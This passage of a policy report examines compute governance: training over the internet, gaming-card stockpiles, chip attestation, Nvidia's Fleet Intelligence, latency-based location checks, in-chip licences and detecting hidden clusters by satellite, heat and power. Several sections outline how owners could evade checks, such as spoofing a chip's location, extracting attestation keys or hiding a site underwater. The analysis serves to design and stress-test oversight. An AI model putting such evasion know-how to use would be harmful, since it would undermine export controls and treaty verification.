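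DiLoCo seems to become less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result. A developer might accept that if it had no other way to train, but a company that could build a data centre would have little reason to.

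DiLoCo removes the need for fast links between sites, but not within them. Ideally, each copy of the model still trains on chips in one place with fast connections, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Each site must also normally hold the whole model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out that this leaves most such methods limited by GPU memory (*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, 2026). At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32 GB card could fully train a model of about 2 billion parameters, much smaller than the models it can run.

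Large companies are developing these methods for their own reasons. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is about keeping a huge training run going when chips fail. In its simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training with automatic recovery did useful work 40 per cent of the time. Splitting the chips into 16 loosely connected groups raised this to 86 per cent.

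### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues used a method from the DiLoCo family to train Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections. They describe it as the largest collaborative training run of its kind by compute and model size. Anyone could take part without approval. A blockchain coordinated the participants, and an automatic scoring system checked and rewarded their work.

In each round, every participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, over links of at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. The machines were training about 94.5 per cent of the time. Compression shrank the updates to less than a hundredth of their original size. The system accepted updates from at most 20 participants in each round, and from 16.9 on average. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The number could be higher, because Lidin and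 colleagues counted blockchain identifiers, which can pass from one owner to another.

None of this training used gaming cards. Each participant was supposed to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation, and some had more. Full training of a model this size takes roughly 1,160 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, and eight B200s have about 1,440 GB. A participant using RTX 5090s would have needed 37 of them to reach 1,160 GB, with much slower links between the cards.

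Eight B200s also exceed the draft treaty's limits on both computing power and memory, by Nvidia's published specifications, so every participant with the expected hardware would have had to register. The run shows that developers can train a fairly large model without putting all their chips in one building, but not that they can do so on hardware that wouldn't need to be registered.

Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, scoring 80.6 against 84.3. Meta used almost twice as much training text, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled.

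Covenant-72B's training run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about one twentieth of the compute at which the EU's rules for systemic risk begin, about one two-hundredth of California's threshold, and less than half the compute of the smallest run that the draft treaty would ban. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest completed training runs conducted over the internet at between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a range that includes Covenant-72B and is about a thousand times below the largest frontier runs.

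### Training runs that used gaming cards

Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, gets around the memory problem by splitting the model into stages. According to the company's *What is Agora?*, each device holds one stage and passes its results to a device holding the next. Several devices hold copies of each stage, so the run can continue when a device leaves. Slow connections hinder larger models less, because the arithmetic grows faster than the data the devices have to exchange.

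Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part in training one 7.5-billion-parameter model. That is a large number of GPUs for a small model.

Volunteers supplied only 8 per cent of the compute used to train Pluralis-8B, according to the run's dashboard, and Pluralis supplied the rest. The whole network had about the same theoretical speed as 29 H100s, but achieved 20.5 per cent of that speed in practice. Pluralis gives a figure of 40 per cent for a comparable model trained on eight H100s in one place.

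In September 2026 the company trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens to test its upgraded system. This works out at about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of the compute used to train Covenant-72B and 1/2,000 of the EU threshold. Home GPUs can contribute to training a model from scratch, but so far the models have been small and the compute tiny by frontier standards.

### Could scattered machines catch up?

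Training over the internet is growing quickly from this low base. Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to find enormous amounts of hardware. It expects slow connections to be less of an obstacle and thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably technically feasible.

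Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, is one guide to how much hardware people might contribute. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU threshold but far below the current frontier. A fixed legal threshold can therefore fail before training over the internet catches up with the largest companies. In Rahman's modelling, developers could also cross some training thresholds using clusters too small to need registering.

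Frontier developers have also begun to spread training across multiple sites, but those sites are large data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and that Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. It predicts that power shortages will make this more common. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that companies will build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on distant ones. In either case, a regulator would be looking for very large buildings.

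### The Chinese stockpile forecast

Someone could also buy enormous numbers of gaming cards and put them in one place. IAPS studied whether Chinese organisations might do this to get around US export controls. Its forecast runs to 2035, but IAPS made it before August 2025, and both the cards and the rules have changed since.

IAPS simulated three scenarios:

- In the baseline, the buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke tighter controls. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and policy on consumer GPUs didn't change much.
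- In the second, they invest massively and keep broad access to the market. IAPS thought this implausible, because the US would probably respond, and treated it as an upper bound.
- In the third, better enforcement restricts legal purchases and the buyers also have to smuggle.

IAPS estimated that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number by about two thirds. Data-centre GPUs would be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025, rising to five times by 2035. But gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, so at a third of the speed they still provide more than three times as much training per dollar, before the cost of electricity, servers and engineers.

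IAPS concluded that the stockpile could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with the compute IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. The stockpile would still fall short of the frontier, and would probably provide at most a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips.

A stockpile like this would be easier to find than a student's card. By Nvidia's power rating, 100,000 RTX 5090s could draw more than 57 megawatts, over twice as much as the 20,000-chip supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues considered easy to detect. The finished site would exceed the threshold even if each card fell below it when purchased.

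It is unclear whether anyone has built one. IAPS thought the decision to build one would depend largely on how good China's own chips became, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services. US policy has since changed. The case-by-case reviews that began in January 2026 could give Chinese companies a legal route to better chips such as the H200, which would make gaming cards less attractive. The November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies restricts access to foreign cloud services, which could make gaming cards more attractive again.

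Replicating GPT-4 is no longer much of a reason to stockpile consumer hardware. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 per cent on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Qwen3-32B scored 67 per cent at full precision, and anyone can download it and run it at 4 bits on a single RTX 5090.

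## What hardware attestation and location checks prove

Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs can use attestation to sign a report on their own identity and firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device. If an authority made these reports a licence condition, it could confirm remotely that the chips in the server hall were the ones on its register. It would still learn nothing about the firm's twenty cards, or about a gaming card running Qwen3-32B in a bedroom, which sends no such reports.

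### From the factory key to a pass or fail

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, a long number stored where ordinary software cannot read it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Only the secret key can produce that chip's signatures, which anyone with the public key can check.

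When the chip starts, a small fixed program measures the firmware by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The chip keeps the hash in protected memory.

A verifier, which could be the manufacturer's server or a regulator's, then sends the chip a random number it has never used before. The chip signs that number together with its measurements:

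reply = sign(secret key, random number + firmware measurements)

The random number prevents an owner from selling the chip and then resending a recorded reply every day. Each challenge needs a new signature, so the owner must still have access to the chip, or at least to its key.

The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and checks that the reply contains the right random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of firmware versions the manufacturer has approved, and passes the device if everything matches.

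Passing an attestation check is much better evidence than a serial number on a label, because a non-working replica has no key to sign with. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses the case and suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation from a powered-on chip as confirmation.

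All this depends on the key staying secret. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken some attestation systems from Intel and AMD, and both companies replied that they don't design against such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, because the bank can choose a provider whose physical security it trusts. It is less reassuring for a regulator, because the person under inspection owns the chip and may have years of private access to it.

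Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware, so that a stolen key would not be enough to impersonate it. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already includes most of this process in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The company introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

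The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects telemetry, or measurements the server takes of itself, including power draw, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory bandwidth, errors, and the condition of the links between GPUs. It sends these to Nvidia's cloud service, which shows the whole fleet on a dashboard and alerts the customer to problems. The purpose is mainly commercial, since an overheating or idle GPU costs its owner money.

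NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data but does not change the server's configuration. The company has also published the source code so that customers can see what the agent sends. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU or alter its behaviour.

For attestation, the agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to a separate Nvidia service. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. These checks run daily or whenever the customer requests one.

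Fleet Intelligence supports data-centre chips from the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it attests only the last two. The H100, a Hopper chip, can also sign attestation reports, and developers have used that ability in a location-checking prototype, so the restriction seems to come from the service and not the chip. For now, H100 owners get telemetry but no pass-or-fail attestation result, and A100 owners get neither. The RTX 5090 is also a Blackwell chip, but the service covers only data-centre products.

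A regulator would have to treat the telemetry and the attestation differently. Nvidia says the chip signs the firmware measurements, but does not say it signs the power and temperature readings, which pass through software on a server the owner controls. Those readings are useful to an owner who wants accurate figures, but they are weaker evidence than the signed measurements if the owner has a reason to falsify them.

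The regulator would also depend heavily on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, supplies the reference values and runs the service that checks whether a chip passes. The regulator could run its own verifier but would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which it said covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that no outside party has checked the figure and that Nvidia did not say how many GPUs it has sold in total. Barnett estimates that a single cluster for training frontier models might contain 100,000 GPUs.

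Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every user of the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

### What a missing reply means

Suppose the register lists 5,000 Blackwell chips in the licensed hall, and 4,990 return valid replies. The authority has good evidence that those 4,990 exist and are running approved firmware. The other ten may be broken, awaiting repair or in another country, but the authority has their serial numbers and knows who is responsible for them.

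The firm's twenty cards also send no reply, but nobody has noticed because the verifier never sent them a challenge. It has no address for them and no key to check. The same is true of an old A100 in a university, a gaming card in a student's bedroom and a rack of smuggled B200s in a disused factory. A registered chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply either, but the authority has a record of it.

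A valid reply therefore shows that a known device is present and in a known state, but a missing reply could have almost any cause. Attestation can identify licensed machines but cannot search for others, so even if all 5,000 chips in the hall replied, the authority would not know whether there were 50,000 undeclared chips elsewhere.

Research on verification often does not address undeclared compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, proposes a way to collect evidence about the work a declared cluster does, but explicitly excludes preventing undeclared compute from its scope.

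Attestation can still help with a search in two ways. An inspector already in a building can tick off the chips that give valid replies and concentrate on the rest. And if the register began at the factory and included every new chip, any chip that later went missing would have an entry and a last known owner. However, a factory register of data-centre GPUs would leave out gaming cards. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, the location-checking bill before Congress, have stressed that it is aimed only at data-centre GPUs, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

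### Identity, firmware, location, user and workload

An authority may want to know a chip's identity, firmware and location, as well as who uses it and for what. No single check establishes all of these.

| Check | Device identity | Firmware state | Location | User | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Telemetry | As reported by the server | As reported by the server | As reported by the server | No | Clues, such as power and memory use |
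| Timed, signed replies | Yes | Only if the reply includes it | Maximum distance from known servers | No | No |
| Operating licence in the chip | Yes | Depends on the design | Only with a location check | No | At most, the total amount |

The user's identity is the hardest thing to establish from the hardware. The hall's chips could pass every attestation and be at their registered location while a company in another country rented them over the internet. Only the operator's customer records could reveal that. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat verifying users as a separate task, in which exporters examine corporate filings and ownership.

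The checks also don't show what the chips are computing, so they would not reveal the hall's unlawful training at night. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper in favour of the bill, presents this as a privacy protection, because location software would not reveal what models a customer trains or what data it uses.

Attestation can in principle cover the software a customer runs. Some cloud services already measure a whole virtual machine at start-up and include the result in a signed report. A regulator could then check that an approved program had started, but only if the operator agreed to run nothing else. Few operators would accept that condition for ordinary commercial work.

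### Turning milliseconds into kilometres

A location check adds a stopwatch to attestation. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip through fibre means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark, because a reply from farther away would take longer.

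Satellite navigation would be more precise than the timing method, but its signals often can't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The timing method needs no aerial and probably no new hardware on recent AI chips.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) gives an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. Part of North Korea is within that distance, but IAPS thinks it extremely unlikely that a chip there could reply so quickly, given the country's poor connections.

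In the second version of the example, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The signal now takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km away. A circle with that radius contains Shanghai and all of Japan, so the check can't rule out smuggling, but it doesn't prove it either.

A slow reply is weak evidence of distance because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.

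A regulator would therefore set a time limit and treat any chip that replies more slowly as unverified. A tighter limit catches more diverted chips but also flags more chips that are where they should be. The strictest version assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, which no cable or radio link could beat. Under that assumption, the same 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. IAPS's experiments suggested that a scheme like this might fail more than half the time to clear chips that really were nearby. Better calibration might lower that rate, but IAPS had not solved the problem.

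### From one circle to a map

With several landmarks, each reply places the chip within a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two difficulties: converting response times into distances and combining the distances into a position.

An unsigned paper, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on IAPS's work and proposes a way to handle both. The landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them. Since their positions are known, these tests show how far signals usually travel in a given time on that region's networks. The system draws a curve that about 95 per cent of the test distances fall below, and uses it to convert each delay into a probable maximum distance.

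Each landmark then sends the chip a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps the fastest. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply is the closest to the true travel time. The landmarks sign their results and share them to calculate the region where the chip probably is.

This gives a smaller area than the simple formula, but the calculation relies on statistics as well as physics. Some chips that are in the right place will occasionally appear to be in the wrong one. The unsigned paper therefore recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when suspicious readings form a consistent pattern.

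Most GPUs cannot run the exchange by themselves, so the server's main processor has to contact the landmarks, pass on the challenge and return the GPU's signed reply. The processor must not be able to create that signature itself, or it could answer for a GPU somewhere else. Time spent on signing and relaying counts as travel time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

### How accurate the trials were

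The unsigned paper cites a 2022 study in Europe that achieved a median error of under 100 km with 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study in the United States that achieved similar precision with 450. IAPS cites a 2023 study with a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed. In each study, half the estimates had errors larger than the median.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a rented cloud machine. The method accepted the machine's true location and rejected nine of eleven decoy sites around the world, but it could not exclude the other two. One of the 169 measuring points that responded gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong, and the software discarded it. A regulator would need to verify the locations of its own measuring points before using them to dispute where someone's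 hardware is.

Estimates for AI chips fall in a similar range. CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best, citing a press account of work by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

That is enough to distinguish Tokyo from Shanghai, but not to settle every border case. A strait about a kilometre wide separates Singapore from Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, and no internet timing test could reliably show which side a chip is on. An inspector could not use such a test to find the firm's back room either, because a circle 32 km in radius can contain an entire city.

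Most of these trials located ordinary computers whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers could shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. IAPS expects that registering where each chip should be and adding landmarks near high-risk areas would make such deception considerably harder.

IAPS compares location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. IAPS thinks the checks would deter companies that are afraid of being caught, and probably many smugglers who want to stay hidden. A government that doesn't care about discovery could still evade them, at some extra expense. This assessment seems fair if regulators use the checks to choose whom to investigate, but the checks would be a poor basis for automatic punishment.

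The technology is fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports IAPS's estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. The H100 prototype used servers from Google's cloud, so a regulator might not need to build its own network.

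Nvidia has developed a location check that uses delays to its own servers to estimate roughly which country a chip is in, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which relays a Reuters report. TecnoAndroid reported after the November announcement that the company had not explained exactly how it would verify locations during government audits.

### Chips in crates and closed networks

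A chip has to be installed, switched on and connected before it can reply to a landmark, so the method gives little visibility between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. This gap is serious because, according to Transformer, smuggling typically happens in transit along established trade routes.

Regulators could reduce the gap by giving each exported chip on the register a deadline for its first reply. If a crate disappeared on the way, its chips would then at least be listed as overdue. But the deadline would have to allow for slow construction and late deliveries, so the chips could have been running elsewhere for months by the time it passed.

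Chips also go offline later for legitimate reasons. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* would require owners to report sales and retirements so that chips could not disappear from the record without explanation. Some secure data centres never connect to the internet. According to CAIS Action Fund, the Chip Security Act would let them use on-site audits or certification by a US-headquartered company instead.

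Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that needs no network. The authority picks serial numbers at random and tells the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline leaves little time to retrieve a chip from another country.

Random selection allows a small sample to reveal missing chips. Suppose the hall were outside the US and 250 of its 5,000 chips were missing. If the authority requested 50 at random, it would have about a 92 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. The disruption might be tolerable, since operators already replace failed chips. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. Staff at the receiving office would still have to recognise a replica or a chip with someone else's serial number,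 and attestation could help them do so.

Like attestation, random returns only work for chips that are already on a list.

### Licences that expire inside the chip

If a chip needed a regularly renewed licence to operate, regulators wouldn't have to find it when its owner stopped reporting. Without renewal, it would eventually stop or slow down wherever it was.

CNAS (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, describes a security module that links the chip's operation to a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The process would work roughly as follows:

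1. The regulator signs a licence for one particular chip, valid until a certain date or for a certain amount of computing.
2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature.
3. The chip keeps track of the time or computing it has used.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

The owner could deliver the licence to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Researchers call this offline licensing. An expiry date requires a clock that the owner can't turn back, which is difficult to build into a chip. A licence that expires after a set number of operations avoids that problem, but heavy users would need to renew it more often.

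Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, studied the counting approach. According to Ansari's summary of their analysis, the H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers, and engineers could add logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. But the existing counters are for debugging and are accessible through firmware, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

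To enforce a licence, a chip has to store a record of how much of its allowance has been used that survives a loss of power, reject older firmware that lacks the licence check, and tie the check to circuits the chip can't work without. Otherwise an owner could remove the restriction and keep using the processor. Building these protections in securely requires a new chip design.

One such design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to block essential circuits if the licence ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, and space is evidently not the main obstacle. Ansari reports an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.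 If development began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Licensing may be possible sooner, without new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that a firmware update could add offline licensing to some existing chips within a year. Those chips would need to check that their firmware is genuine, prevent a return to older versions and have secure memory that survives a loss of power. This approach offers less protection against physical tampering than new hardware would. It also depends on owners installing the update on chips they already have, and an owner with something to hide has little reason to do so.

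Another option is to enclose an existing chip and a trusted processor in a tamper-proof case that would, for example, destroy the chip if somebody tried to open the case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a version for location checks would take one to two years, and mass production and retrofitting another year. This would avoid waiting for a new AI chip, but it would require access to every old one.

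*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends that BIS stagger its deadlines, because location checks can use functions already on advanced chips, while other mechanisms may need years of research.

Operating licences are also much more controversial than location checks. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no "kill switches" and that such switches are a bad idea. The Chip Security Act would not require them, and CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation. There are also non-commercial objections, since a regulator's mistake or the theft of its signing key could affect every chip under the scheme.

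CNAS would use operating licences mainly for data-centre AI chips. Gaming cards would keep working indefinitely without a licence, and so would any data-centre chips sold before the scheme began.

### Attestation on consumer devices

Attestation is already common on ordinary computers and phones, which might suggest that a regulator could extend it to home AI hardware. Most recent PCs have a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or an equivalent function inside the processor. Microsoft officially requires one for Windows 11. As the computer starts, each piece of software measures the next, and the TPM adds the measurement to a running record:

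new record = hash(old record + measurement of the next program)

Removing an entry changes every record after it. The TPM can sign the final value for a remote verifier, much as a data-centre GPU signs its measurements. Companies use this to check employees' laptops before letting them onto an internal network.

The TPM's record can include the start-up code on a graphics card, so adding a different card may change the record. But the TPM's signature comes from the PC, not the card. It doesn't give the card's serial number or show what the card did after start-up. Home users can usually switch the TPM off or install another operating system, and a PC can still run an AI model without a TPM.

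Phones have similar checks. A banking app on Android can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a genuine, certified device, and Apple offers app developers a comparable service. The app receives a result about the device, but usually not a permanent serial number that a government could register. Owners who replace Android with another operating system may lose access to some banking apps, but their phones still work.

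Mobile networks have something closer to a register. Every phone sends an identification number, its IMEI, when it connects to the network. The network can check the number against a list of stolen phones and refuse service to any phone on it. IAPS cites this as a familiar form of remote attestation. Blocking works because most people want a phone that can connect to a mobile network, although a blocked phone can still use Wi-Fi.

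Computer games provide the closest comparison, because gaming PCs often contain powerful graphics cards. Riot Games requires Windows 11 players of *Valorant* to have a TPM and Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at start-up. In 2025 Activision added remote attestation to *Call of Duty*, so that an outside server checks the PC's start-up state. Millions of people accept these conditions and anti-cheat software with deep access to their computers.

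Players accept anti-cheat checks to play online. The game company can refuse to connect a PC that fails, and a player who objects to the check can play something else. Once an open-weight model is on the owner's disk, it can run without connecting to a company that could refuse it. A student could pass the anti-cheat check, close the game and then use the same graphics card to run a downloaded model with the network cable unplugged.

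## Finding undeclared hardware from outside

An authority looking for undeclared hardware can study satellite images, read electricity meters, measure heat, watch internet traffic or follow sales. Even a PC that is disconnected from the internet draws electricity, gives off heat and was sold to its owner by someone. Satellite images and power records work fairly well on sites with 10,000 or more H100s. On the published evidence, neither can reliably pick out a cluster just above sixteen H100s, the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin to require registration.

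### Power on one scale

A site that uses more power needs more cooling equipment, gives off more heat and is easier to notice on the grid. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, so a cluster's power in kilowatts is roughly its number of H100s.

| Site | Power | What else uses about as much |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090, at full load | about 0.8 kW | A microwave oven |
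| Home car charger (32 amps at 230 volts) | 7.4 kW | An electric shower |
| The firm's twenty RTX 5090s, cards only | 11.5 kW | One and a half car chargers |
| 16 H100s | about 16 kW | Two car chargers |
| 100 H100s | about 100 kW | A mid-size business with a lot of refrigeration |
| 1,000 H100s | about 1,000 kW (1 MW) | A large hospital |
| 10,000 H100s | about 10,000 kW (10 MW) | A factory that runs day and night |
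| Google's Omaha data centre | 237,000 kW (237 MW), computing equipment only | 32,000 car chargers |

The figures for Omaha come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. A British house with a 100-amp supply can draw 23 kW, enough to run sixteen H100s if the owner doesn't switch on much else.

### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute uses commercial satellite images to study large AI data centres. Its analysts look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, together with a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

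The analysts then estimate the site's power from its cooling:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. But the method can produce large errors if analysts mistake the type of cooling. They once did this at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

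On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. But its searches usually start with a company announcement, a news story or a planning document. In one case, its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. A developer hiding a data centre wouldn't announce the county, so analysts would lack that starting point. Epoch AI also warns that it can miss sites below 100 MW, and that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

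Joshua Clymer's classifier, which identifies data centres in satellite images, is a better test of searching by appearance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, the largest of which used 3.2 MW.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the drop to the type of cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which looks odd because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but these don't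 help much when the air conditioning is ordinary.

Four missed sites are a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 H100s is based on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Even a site well below the limit could break the rules. A building with 1,000 H100s could pass for a small hospital from above. Running at half their theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips would take about twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which the draft treaty bans training, and about four months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

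### Heat

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising because a large site can hide its machines more easily than their heat. They also note that a developer could try to hide the heat by building underground or releasing it into a large body of water.

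Thermal images are a good way to tell whether a known data centre is running. In *From land clearing to thermal signatures*, the construction-monitoring company SynMax describes flying a drone over a 50 MW building with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were in place but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet operating. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, already knew where the building was.

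Water can hide much of a data center's heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a hidden underwater site could support a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. Thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting a site during construction, and underwater microphones might detect a finished one if treaty parties agreed to install them. Construction of an underground site can pass for mining or civil engineering, but the site may be easier to detect once it is running.

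Small clusters don't need such measures. Sixteen H100s give off less heat than a typical British gas boiler at full output, and a gaming PC gives off less than half as much as a fan heater. A thermal camera might show that one room is warmer than the rest of the building, but a sauna, a pottery kiln or a bakery would also warm a room.

### Electricity records

A data centre that is busy all the time uses almost as much power at 3 a.m. as at noon, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could search its records for large loads that hardly vary.

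Above 10 MW, the list of candidates might be short enough to check one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. US officials had identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW.

At 1 MW, there are between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, and the utility would also have to rule out large hospitals, hotels and cold stores. At 100 kW, a site looks like any mid-size business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States has millions of those. Getting electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, and the records miss a site that generates its own power.

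An electricity bill is more likely to reveal a cluster in a house than one in a commercial building. Sixteen H100s running all month would use about 11,500 kilowatt-hours, more than ten times as much as an average American home, so the household's bill would look very odd. If the same machines were in an office above a restaurant, the bill might not attract attention.

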